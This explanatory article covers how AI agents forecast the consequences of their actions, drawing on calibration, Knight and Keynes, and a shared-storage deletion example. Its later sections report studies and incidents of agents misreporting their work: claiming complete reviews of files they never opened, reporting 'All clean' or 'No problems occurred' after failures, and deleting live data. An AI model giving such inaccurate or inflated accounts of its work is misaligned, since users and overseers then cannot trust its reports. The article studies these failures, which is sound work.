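# Disclosing the limits of an AI system's own forecasts of consequences

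## What an AI's forecast of consequences is and how it can fall short

Many AI systems now answer people's questions and also act on their behalf by editing files, sending messages, buying things and running programs. A system's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who can approve or refuse what it proposes. A forecast of consequences is the system's statement of what a proposed action will lead to. Disclosing the limits of that forecast means also telling the principal what the system has not checked, which effects it cannot predict, and where its picture of the world may be wrong.

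A forecast can also be unstated. An assistant that deletes a file without comment has acted on the assumption that nobody needs it, and that assumption counts as a forecast.

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads, on which they can try out alternatives before acting (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The counterpart in AI is the world model, which produces the forecasts. At its core, a world model takes the current state of an environment and an action, and predicts the state that follows (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, *Agentic World Modeling*, 2026). A policy is what picks the action. In the notation of Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a policy is π(a | h, g), the probability of each action a given the history h and the task g, while the relevant kind of world model is p(o′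 | h, a), the probability of each next observation o′ given the history and one particular action. A world model can be part of the system that acts or a separate tool that the system consults, and *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses the term for both.

### How a language-model agent arrives at a forecast

A language model is a program that continues text by predicting the next word or fragment of a word, which it learns to do from a vast body of writing. A language-model agent couples the model to a second program, the harness, which runs the commands the model writes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle: the harness passes the principal's request to the model, the model replies with a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. This cycle can repeat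 hundreds of times in a session.

Suppose an office manager asks an AI assistant to delete unused files from the company's shared storage to save money. At some point the assistant has to predict what deleting a particular folder will do, either by stating a prediction or by simply assuming one.

An AI system starts its forecast with what it can recall from training. The training text contains many accounts of people deleting things and what happened next, and a model that learns to continue such accounts learns a good deal about which results follow which actions. Researchers disagree about how much it learns. The computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that language models of the present design lack world models in principle. Zhu takes the middle position that predicting text can implicitly teach a model about the world, but that a plausible continuation need not be an accurate prediction.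 On this view, ordinary training does not guarantee accurate predictions for unfamiliar actions or long chains of events.

The assistant then lists folders, checks file sizes and opens the access logs. It can now base its forecast on the actual company, but only on the part it can see. For this reason, Zhu's framework separates the state of the environment from the observation that reaches the agent. Here the observation includes the access logs, but whether anybody will need the folder next spring is part of the state.

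From what it recalls and has read, the assistant infers that no reads means no users, and that no users means no harm. Chu and colleagues distinguish systems that predict a single step from systems that can chain steps together and compare whole courses of action. In a chain, each prediction is an input to the next, so an early mistake carries into later predictions.

Some agents add a simulation, in which a model, sometimes a specialised one, writes out what the environment would return if the command ran. For *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained two language models on more than ten million recorded interactions with terminals, websites, phones and other software, and had another model mark their predictions against the real output. The larger model scored 58.71 out of 100, the best overall result in June 2026, just ahead of a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, at 58.25. These scores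 measure the quality of the predictions, not the percentage that were right. All three of the judging models that the team compared gave factual correctness the lowest marks of the five qualities assessed. For things that were already in the environment before the session began, such as the contents of existing files, the judges required only that the prediction be plausible, because no simulator could have that information. Whether the company in the storage case has working backups is a fact of this kind.

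More often the agent's own model imagines the consequences, and this may not add any information. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) tested this in a text-based household game where a planning program could work out the best move exactly. At each of 1,590 decisions, three mid-sized open models rated four candidate actions. When the models were shown the true result of each action, the share of correct choices rose by 8 to 11 percentage points. When they read their own imagined results instead, the share changed by at most 1.2 points. The smallest model imagined success for 86% of the actions that would have failed. Over whole games, self-simulation raised one model's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, even though two thirds of the objects it imagined finding were not there. A note that only repeated what the agent had seen earlier produced most of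 the same gain, so Chen and Chen conclude that self-simulation mainly restates what the agent already believes. The test used a toy game and models well below the current frontier, so the numbers will not carry over to an office assistant. The mechanism might, since a long and detailed forecast may contain no more evidence than the short one it grew from.

### The theorem that general agents contain world models

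There is a mathematical argument that any sufficiently capable agent must have a world model, whatever its design. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with finitely many states, in which every state is reachable from every other, the rules never change and the agent sees everything. The agent must be good at goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence: for each of them, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. From such an agent's choices alone, they prove, an observer can reconstruct the probabilities that govern the environment. The observer offers the agent either-or goals, for instance "make this action produce that result at most k times in n tries, or else more than k times". The agent's pick reveals which half is likelier, and the value of k at which it switches sides gives an estimate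 of the probability. If the true probability is P, the estimate misses it by no more than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The bound shrinks as the agent gets better or handles longer goals, but it does not reach zero. Relative to the event's probability, it is loosest for rare events such as accidents, where a forecaster would want it tight. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.1 for an event with probability 0.5. For an event with probability 0.001, it is at most about 0.007, which is nearly seven times the probability, so the guarantee is compatible with a model in which the event never happens. Richens and colleagues also conclude that an imperfect agent need not learn rare transitions at all. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not learn any transitions.

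The assumptions also fit the storage case badly. The theorem requires a way back to the earlier state, and there is none if a deletion is permanent. It also requires full visibility, and the assistant does not see the whole company. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops the visibility requirement and also covers agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. But Cifuentes adds that an agent in a partly hidden environment can reach a goal without knowing that it has done so. Richens and colleagues likewise claim only that a model exists in the agent's pattern of choices, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Good behaviour therefore does not prove that a verbal forecast is good, because an agent's choices could encode the right probability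 while the sentence it writes for its principal is wrong.

### The storage example and four kinds of limit

In the shared storage, the assistant has found a large folder with no reads in 90 days of logs. It proposes deleting the folder and forecasts that the company will pay less for storage and that nobody will be affected.

Some possible bad outcomes are known risks, meaning that the system has identified them and can give them at least a rough probability. For example, if about one in fifty deletions in past clean-ups led somebody to ask for a file back, the assistant can report that risk and its rough probability, and the manager can weigh it against the savings. Ignorance, by contrast, is a lack of the evidence, concepts or reliable model needed to identify an outcome or give it a meaningful probability. The assistant's forecast contains four kinds of ignorance.

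The assistant has not asked the finance team about the folder. This is an unchecked matter, meaning something the system could have examined but did not. The term also covers a check that could not have found the problem. The log search may be one of these, because 90 days of logs can miss a spreadsheet that the accountants open once a year.

The staff's reaction is unpredictable. They may not care, or they may stop trusting the shared drive and start keeping private copies on their laptops, which would be a bigger loss than the folder. More searching would not settle it, because the reaction depends on choices people have not yet made. For a related reason, Chu and colleagues treat the social world as a separate domain from software. Beliefs, goals and norms, rather than program rules, govern what happens in the social world.

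The assistant assumes that backups exist. If they don't, its model of the company is wrong, and so is every prediction that depends on them, most importantly that a mistake can be undone. Backups can also exist but be useless. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. The founder, Jer Crane, noted that the backups were on the same storage volume as the data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, so a single command deleted both. A case from September 2026 shows more directly how an agent can misunderstand its environment. An agent rebuilding a test environment treated Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere, as ordinary folders. It followed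 them into the live files and deleted about 48,000, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. That account is based on a TechRadar story whose headline includes the word "allegedly".

Finally, an action may have an effect that the assistant has not thought of. For example, the company may be in a lawsuit, and a court may have ordered it to keep all its records. If this possibility has never occurred to the assistant, rather than being considered and judged unlikely, philosophers and economists call the condition unawareness. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes what looks like a real case, in which an agent trying to keep a secret for someone other than its owner removed its own mail server without realising that its owner would lose the use of it too. From outside, though, it is hard to tell whether an agent never considered an effect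 or considered it and dismissed it.

The four kinds overlap. The assistant could have checked the backups, so its false assumption about them is also an unchecked matter, and asking the finance team might have revealed the lawsuit. The kinds differ in what the assistant can know about each gap. It can know that it never asked finance and that it cannot predict how staff will react. But it does not realize that its assumption about the backups is wrong, and it has not thought to ask whether there is a lawsuit.

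### Approving what one cannot foresee

Gaps in a forecast do more harm when the principal cannot work out the consequences alone, which is often the case. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. In 31 of them, the request for approval gave the user too little information because it showed a command but not its effects. For example, a user who approves a short installation script has authorised whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, including a few of those 31, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, which the researchers attribute to the large number of approval requests.

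The agent also doesn't reliably notice the harm afterwards. In 68% of the reports that recorded its reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. One agent announced "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Among the data losses where the report made clear whether the user could recover the data, 40% were partly or wholly permanent. People publish such reports because something went wrong, so these percentages describe how failures unfold but don't measure how common they are.

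*Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts this with a chatbot's mistakes. A reader can spot a wrong answer and discard it before anything outside the conversation has changed. An agent that goes ahead usually does so silently and leaves no record of what it did not know or what it assumed instead. The office manager is in much the same position before the deletion. The screen shows a command and a sentence saying that nobody uses the folder and that the files can be recovered. An assistant that had restored a test file from the backup that morning could have written the same sentence as one that had only assumed the backup worked, and the manager could not tell which one was asking.

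## Reporting a risk versus reporting ignorance

If an AI assistant tells an office manager "There is a 10% chance that somebody will need this folder," the number does not show how much evidence is behind the forecast. It may be based on years of company records, or it may be a guess that the assistant turned into a number because the manager asked for one. The manager has good reason to treat these cases differently, perhaps by going ahead if the forecast is based on records but asking the finance team first if it is a guess.

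In economics the distinction goes back to Frank Knight. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Knight sorted probabilities by their basis. The chances for a fair die can be calculated from its symmetry. For house fires, an insurer has to count past fires among similar houses. The third kind, estimates, has no valid class of similar cases to count. Knight's example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, who estimates the outcome and also judges how far to trust that estimate. Knight thought the decision depends as much on this trust as on the estimate itself.

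He also thought these categories differ only by degree, since no two houses are exactly alike and no business decision is wholly without precedent. A forecast about the shared storage can likewise fall between a known risk and ignorance. If the company has no records of earlier deletions, the assistant can borrow figures from similar companies, but the less similar those companies are, the closer the result comes to a guess.

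In *A Treatise on Probability*, also from 1921, John Maynard Keynes described the position in between by separating the probability of a conclusion from the "weight" of the evidence behind it. Probability depends on the balance of evidence for and against, while weight depends on how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes compared an urn that holds black and white balls in equal numbers with an urn in which the proportion is unknown. The probability of drawing white is one half for both urns, but it has more weight behind it when the proportion is known. He returned to the idea in his *General Theory*. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts a footnote there in which he warned that "very uncertain" does not mean "very improbable". An assistant that puts the chance of a lawsuit at 1% without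 having looked into it is describing something both improbable and very uncertain.

### Two forecasts that both say 10%

Simple arithmetic shows the effect of weight. Suppose the bad outcome is that somebody needs a deleted folder, and the assistant has some experience of earlier deletions. Statisticians often use a Beta distribution to describe a forecaster's belief about how often such an outcome occurs. Beta(a, b) works roughly as if the forecaster had seen the bad outcome a times and a good one b times. The probability of a bad outcome next time is a/(a + b), and one more bad outcome raises it to (a + 1)/(a + b + 1).

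A forecaster with evidence equivalent to 1,000 cases might hold Beta(100, 900), and one with evidence equivalent to only 10 cases might hold Beta(1, 9). Both forecast 10%. If somebody then asks for a deleted folder back, the first forecast rises to 101/1,001, or 10.1%, and the second rises to 2/11, or 18.2%.

Before the bad outcome, the two forecasters already differed in the range of frequencies they took seriously. The middle 95% of the distribution runs from about 8% to 12% with 1,000 cases, and from 0.3% to 34% with 10. Even that wide range is valid only if the ten earlier folders were like this one. If they all belonged to the marketing department and this one belongs to finance, the uncertainty is greater than the range suggests, because the calculation doesn't account for errors in its own assumptions.

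### Does weight matter to the decision?

A Bayesian, meaning someone who represents all uncertainty by probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in, would object that the amount of evidence behind a probability doesn't matter for a single choice the manager has to make now. Suppose that deleting the folder saves $300 and that rebuilding it would cost $2,000. With a 10% chance of having to rebuild it, the expected loss is $200, so deletion comes out $100 ahead, whether the 10% is based on 10 cases or 1,000.

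Knight conceded that someone who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls would have to bet as if the chances were equal. Keynes found it plausible that weight should affect decisions, but he struggled to think of a clear example and was not sure that his theory had much practical significance.

People do not seem to bet in the Bayesian way. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Given a choice between betting on red and betting on black, many people choose red. Given a choice between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", many of the same people choose "black or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite, because both bets include yellow. A strict Bayesian regards this pattern as a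 mistake, but others, including Ellsberg, think it is reasonable to avoid a bet when nobody knows the odds.

The storage case does not depend on who is right about Ellsberg's urn, because the manager rarely has to choose immediately. Suppose there are 100 similar folders, and the assistant can delete one and wait a few months before touching the other 99. With evidence equivalent to 10 cases, there is a 10% chance that somebody will need the trial folder. If so, the forecast for each remaining folder rises to 18.2% and the expected loss to about $364, so keeping the 99 folders becomes the better choice. Keeping them avoids an average net loss of about $64 per folder, or $6,300 in all. Since the chance of this warning is one in ten, the trial is worth $630 on average, minus the savings that the company gives up by waiting. With evidence equivalent to 1,000 cases, a single trial is worth nothing,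 because deletion would remain the better choice until 59 trial deletions in a row had gone wrong.

This reply accepts the Bayesian's rules. The probability settles the choice between deleting and keeping, but whether to wait, test or ask first depends on how far new evidence could move that probability, and weight bears on that. Keynes wrote that when knowledge is slight but can be increased, the best course is often to get more of it, though he could find no principle for when to stop. In Bayesian decision theory, the rule is to stop when the expected improvement no longer justifies the time and effort of getting more evidence. But applying that rule requires some idea of what the inquiry might find, and a forecaster who is ignorant enough won't have one.

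An assistant that reports only "10%" therefore leaves out information the manager needs to decide whether to check first. This matters less in an emergency, when there is no time to check, but clearing out old folders is rarely an emergency.

### Intervals and confidence ratings

One way to report weight is to give a range, such as "between 0.3% and 34%". The range can come from a distribution, as above, or it can express a refusal to choose a single probability. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of black could be anything from zero to two thirds, and some theorists hold that a rational person should keep that whole range in mind. A person who judges each bet by the worst probability in the range gives red one third, black zero, "red or yellow" one third and "black or yellow" two thirds. These values reproduce the popular choices. But the rule is so cautious that an assistant that judged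 every deletion by the worst probability it could not exclude would probably never delete anything.

The width of a range is also an unreliable measure of ignorance. Extra evidence usually narrows a range, but not always. Keynes gave an example of a quantity that might be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, with 5 the most likely. If new evidence rules out 6 and 7, the forecaster knows more than before, but the remaining possibilities are more spread out around 5.

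Intelligence analysts keep the likelihood of an event separate from their confidence in the judgement. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for the US intelligence agencies, defines likelihood terms such as "very unlikely" (5–20%) and "likely" (55–80%). Analysts base their confidence rating on the quality of their sources and reasoning. The directive forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Readers can easily take "we have high confidence" to mean that the event will almost certainly happen, when it may mean that the analysts have good evidence for an even chance.

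The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a similar system. It rates confidence by the available evidence and how far that evidence agrees. It also uses likelihood terms with fixed meanings, which differ from the American ones. The IPCC's "likely" means 66–100%. Unless the text indicates otherwise, a likelihood term in its reports implies high or very high confidence. The IPCC therefore often gives no probability when the evidence is weak, which at least keeps readers from mistaking a guess for a measurement.

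An assistant could follow the same practice. It could tell the manager there is about a 10% chance that somebody will need the folder, then add in a separate sentence that its confidence is low because it has seen only ten comparable deletions, none involving finance. This is no harder to read than the number alone, and it also suggests asking someone in finance.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents rate their confidence in each action separately from their doubt about what the user wanted. In two of the tests, half the tasks left out something important, such as the colour of a product, which the agent could ask for. Averaged over five models, the separate ratings made agents better at judging when to ask, but the improvement was uneven, and GPT-5.1 still asked about only a tenth of the incomplete requests in the shopping test.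 Across all the benchmarks, agents completed an average of 27.0% of tasks, against 28.6% with a single confidence score, possibly because they spent some of their reasoning on the ratings. Doubt about a request differs from thin evidence about its consequences, but the result suggests that a single score can hide the reason for an agent's doubt.

### Calibration and discrimination

This doesn't settle whether to believe a forecaster's 10%. Knight noticed that even when a situation is unique, the person judging it may have a track record, and that people often rely on opinions about how good someone's judgement is. Researchers assess AI systems in much the same way, by comparing many forecasts with what happened and looking mainly at calibration and discrimination.

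Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) writes it as Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, where c is the stated probability and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster is calibrated, 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% probability happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that turn out true than to cases that turn out false. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

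A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose the company has 1,000 old folders and somebody will eventually need 100 of them. An assistant that assigns every folder a 10% chance of being needed is perfectly calibrated, because 10% is the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. But its AUROC is 0.5, and it doesn't help the manager decide which folders to keep. A second assistant checks which folders belong to closed projects. It assigns 0% to 800 folders, none of which anybody will need, and 50% to the other 200, which include all 100 needed ones. This assistant is also perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is about 0.94.

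The Brier score captures both qualities. It is the average of (c − Y)², so lower is better. The assistant that always states the base rate scores 0.09, and the assistant that knows about closed projects scores 0.05. As Lin and colleagues explain, the score divides into a penalty for poor calibration, a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones, and a term that depends only on the base rate. Here the calibration penalty is zero for both assistants, and the whole difference of 0.04 comes from telling folders apart. (Developers also use scores of this kind in training.)

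A forecaster can look calibrated by luck. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, had two coding agents forecast how long they would take on each programming task. Both forecast around an hour and a half for most tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked reasonable, but GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were about four times too long. Neither agent could predict much about which tasks would take longer.

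An assistant can be well calibrated on separate events but poorly calibrated on their combination. Suppose it correctly gives the recycle bin and the backup each a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. If they have a common cause, as when backups share a storage volume with the data, both could fail together as often as 10% of the time. If the failures have correlation ρ, the joint probability is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, by a formula that Lin and colleagues give for pairs of events. An assistant that multiplies the two well-calibrated numbers can therefore understate the chance of losing the data by a factor of ten.

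### How well agents predict their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. For each task, one agent wrote a change to the software, and a separate agent using the same model estimated the probability that the change would work. Some estimators saw only the task and the existing code, before any work began. Others reviewed the finished change, and some of those were told to look for bugs before estimating.

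| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted after the work | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average is far too high. The estimates also separated successes from failures poorly. Estimators that reviewed finished work had AUROCs of 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude, which is close to guessing. Estimates made before the work did slightly better on all three models, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, although those estimators had less information. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. In one case, an estimator gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent would have to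 know the exact name of a browser setting. A reviewer who saw the finished change found its logic sound and gave it 82%, but the change failed.

Agents' growing doubt during the work did little to predict whether they would fail. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, but it fell in successful attempts as well as failed ones. GPT's estimate also fell whether or not the attempt succeeded.

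Asking the reviewers for bugs lowered their estimates and roughly doubled the cost per review. Whether the estimates became more informative depended on the model. GPT's average estimate fell by 11 points on changes that worked and 12 points on changes that failed, so it was simply more pessimistic overall. The Gemini and Claude reviewers lowered their estimates more for the failures, and their AUROCs rose to 0.57 and 0.64, though those gains may also be chance, given the sample size.

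Recalibration uses a record of past forecasts and outcomes to convert stated probabilities into more accurate ones. If changes rated 80% have worked 35% of the time, it turns "80%" into "35%". Kaddour and colleagues applied a standard method, Platt scaling, to GPT's ordinary reviews. This cut the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency, from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. But the method keeps forecasts in the same order, so a reviewer that could barely tell good changes from bad ones is no better at telling them apart afterward. It now gives nearly the same probability for every change, much like the assistant that says "10%" about every folder.

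*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found the same with an older model, GPT-4.1, which gave its choices an average probability of 97% when 53% were right. Recalibration removed almost all of this overconfidence but barely changed the AUROC (0.62 compared with 0.64). *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) warns against ranking methods by calibration error alone, since a method can reach an error near zero by making all its scores nearly the same.

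### Results from later models

Newer models than those in that study are still overconfident, though not in every case. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. After the researchers removed faulty and already solved problems, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. The forecasts were more useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the other 70. A mathematician could use these forecasts to decide what to try first, but not to predict how many problems the model would solve.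 Nine successes are too few to make the AUROC precise, and because the model picked the problems itself, the results don't show how it would rate problems it expected to fail.

The direction of the error also varies. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, agents rebuilt existing programs and then guessed their own scores on hidden tests. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently guessed too high, sometimes claiming a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually guessed too low, typically by more than 10 points. But on one very large program, Claude Opus 5 and Sol both guessed around 70%, when their real scores were 7% and 14.5% respectively.

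Some forms of self-assessment work much better. On the questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of the one human who took the test. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that agents researching difficult questions could often tell at the end whether they had the right answer. The average AUROC of their final confidence was 0.85 across five open-weight models. Halfway through the research, however, no signal the team tested had an average AUROC above 0.60, largely because agents kept abandoning one line of search for another. Final confidence is good enough for deciding whether to try a question again, but it comes too late for a deletion, where the manager needs the forecast before the assistant acts.

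Poor forecasts matter because agents act on them. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) let models choose whether to attempt tasks when failure was costly. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too optimistic, so the decisions were often bad. Better estimates might therefore improve decisions without any other change to the agent.

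Better information seems to improve an agent's forecasts more than a request for care. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran agents on scientific tasks under many different settings and compared the score each agent expected with the one it got. Agents were overconfident on average. Detailed task instructions reduced the error, as did a tool that scored the agent's work against the correct answer, but telling agents to verify their answers did not. The tool was unrealistically good, since real work has no answer key, but the comparison suggests that an office assistant will forecast better with access to the company's records than with an instruction to be careful.

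### Success at the task is not the absence of side effects

Most of these studies test whether an agent can predict that it will do what somebody asked. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, for example, success means that the software passes its tests. The equivalent forecast in the storage case is that the folder will be deleted and the bill will go down. An assistant could give that a probability of 99% and be right 99% of the time without any information about whether the accountants need the files. The deletion would count as a success even if it seriously harmed the accountants' work.

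A model that is good at one kind of forecast may not be good at another. GPT-5.6 Sol, which overestimated its scores in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, also tended to overestimate how long its work would take. It was too optimistic about quality and too pessimistic about time, so a correction based on one error would have been little help with the other. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which tested eight models on tasks in physical or simulated surroundings, comes a little closer to testing how well models judge the effects of actions. Every model's confidence was less reliable when it judged what a single step had changed than when it judged how far the task had progressed. But the models judged only changes within the task, and only after they had happened.

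Side effects are also harder to score. A benchmark can run a program's tests automatically, but nobody has a complete list of what a deletion might do to a company, and some of the harm may appear only months later. Without a record of such outcomes, nobody can check or recalibrate the assistant's probabilities. If it estimates a 10% chance of harm to anyone outside the task, the manager can't look up how often such forecasts have come true.

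## What the system has not checked

Even if an assistant has no track record of predicting side effects, the office manager can find out what it checked before making a forecast. If it never asked the finance team about the folder, the manager can ask them. Gaps like this are often the easiest to fill, provided someone knows about them.

It is easy to confuse a question the assistant skipped or checked too weakly with one that remains uncertain after a proper check. Suppose the question is whether anybody still uses the storage folder. The assistant may never have looked into it. It may have searched an access log too short to show a job that runs once a year. Or it may have made every reasonable inquiry, found that an account nobody can trace read the folder once last March, and still not know. The manager needs to know which situation applies, because the sensible response could be to order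 a check, to order a better one, or to decide without an answer.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's evidence as the set of all states of the world that could have produced what it observed. A claim is settled if it is true in every one of those states, refuted if it is false in every one, and open otherwise. "Nobody uses this folder" is open whether the assistant skipped the question, searched a short log or hit a dead end. This helps to explain why reports blur these situations, since the assistant could truthfully write "I have found nobody who uses this folder" in all three.

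### What a clean result is worth

The power of a check is the probability that it would find a problem if there were one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an accounting job reads the folder once a year, and otherwise nobody reads it. The assistant has 90 days of logs and doesn't know when in the year the job would run. The power of its search is 90/365, or about 25%, so it would miss an existing job about 75% of the time.

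Among 1,000 folders like this one, 100 would have the yearly job. The job would appear in the logs for about 25 of them and be missing for about 75. The logs would also be clean for the 900 folders that nobody uses, so about 75 of the 975 folders with clean logs would be in use. The search has therefore lowered the probability that this folder is in use only slightly, from 10% to 7.7%, although it sounds like a thorough check.

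In general, if p is the probability of a problem before the check and w is the check's power, the probability after a clean result is

p(1 − w) / (1 − pw).

This assumes that the check is always clean when there is no problem. Starting from a 10% chance that a yearly job exists, the assistant would need about eleven months of clean logs to get below 1%, so 90 days of logs provide very little evidence. If the job ran every month, 90 days of logs would be certain to show it, and a clean result would rule it out. A report of "no problems found" should therefore state which problems the check could have found.

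Even the 25% depends on not knowing when the job runs. Suppose the manager orders the clean-up in December, when the logs go back to September, and the accountants open the folder every January. The search cannot detect this, so the probability stays at 10%.

Running the same search again wouldn't help because it would miss the same job, but a different check might. If the finance team would remember the job 80% of the time, a "no" from them lowers the probability from 10% to 2.2%, so emailing them is far more informative than the log search. Together the two checks lower it to 1.6%, assuming each misses the job independently of the other.

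Agents sometimes run checks that are very unlikely to detect an error. In a case from *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), GPT-5.4 changed some software and tried to test the change, but the testing program found no tests to run. The agent finished anyway, and the official tests later failed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that kept only the line of a code checker's output confirming that the checker had run. The agent then reported "All clean", but a later check found an error. Another agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

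Zhao and colleagues tested what agents do when a check returns the same result whether or not there is a problem. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel a named person's flight reservation, and two reservations fit the name. When the search tool returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, 36 earlier models acted in 79% of runs, compared with 80% when there really was only one match. Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, acted in 93% to 100% of runs despite the second match. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could do better by looking alone, because if everything an agent is allowed to read is the same in two situations, it must be equally likely to act in both before it asks its first question.

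The newest models did much better when something signaled the gap. If the tool showed one reservation but counted two, they always opened the second and never cancelled either. The earlier models still acted in 54% of runs. The newest models can evidently follow up on a gap they notice. In the storage case, noting at the top of the log search that the records cover only 90 days might be enough to prompt further checks.

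### How often agents admit an incomplete review

Overclaiming means reporting work or checks that were not done, or letting the reader assume they were. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured it with OverclaimBench, a set of five review tasks. The agents had to examine between 100 and 519 files, such as source code or mathematical proofs, then write a short brief and explain how they had scoped the review. The researchers used the record of each run to work out which files the agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as opened if a single line unique to it reached the agent.

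Across 12 models and 1,140 runs, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. They misled the user in 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, claiming a complete review in 52.8% and not mentioning the gap in 27.5%. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported reading all 240 in full.

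Some misleading reports contained no false statements. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments program. This was true, but it had not opened 85 of them. Compiling a file shows that the computer can process it, but reveals little about whether it handles payments correctly.

The researchers had planted defects in the files, so they could also see what the user lost.

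| What happened | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Agent admitted that the review was incomplete | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Agent did not mention the gap | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Agent claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened everything. Agents that admitted a gap missed defects at an even higher rate, partly because many admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot. An admission is therefore a reason for the reader to look further, but not a sign of good work. One run of Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of 240 proofs line by line and that the main gap was 113 unread proofs.

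The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the false claims, because the agents chose how much to read and the tasks differed in difficulty. The link between reading and finding defects is clearer. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had received all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not.

Reading was sometimes a weak check too. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a faulty proof and asked for its approval. When the model approved the proof, its output contained a corrected version of the faulty step, with no note of the change, and a claim that it had checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar proof and described what it expected to find, but they have not established this.

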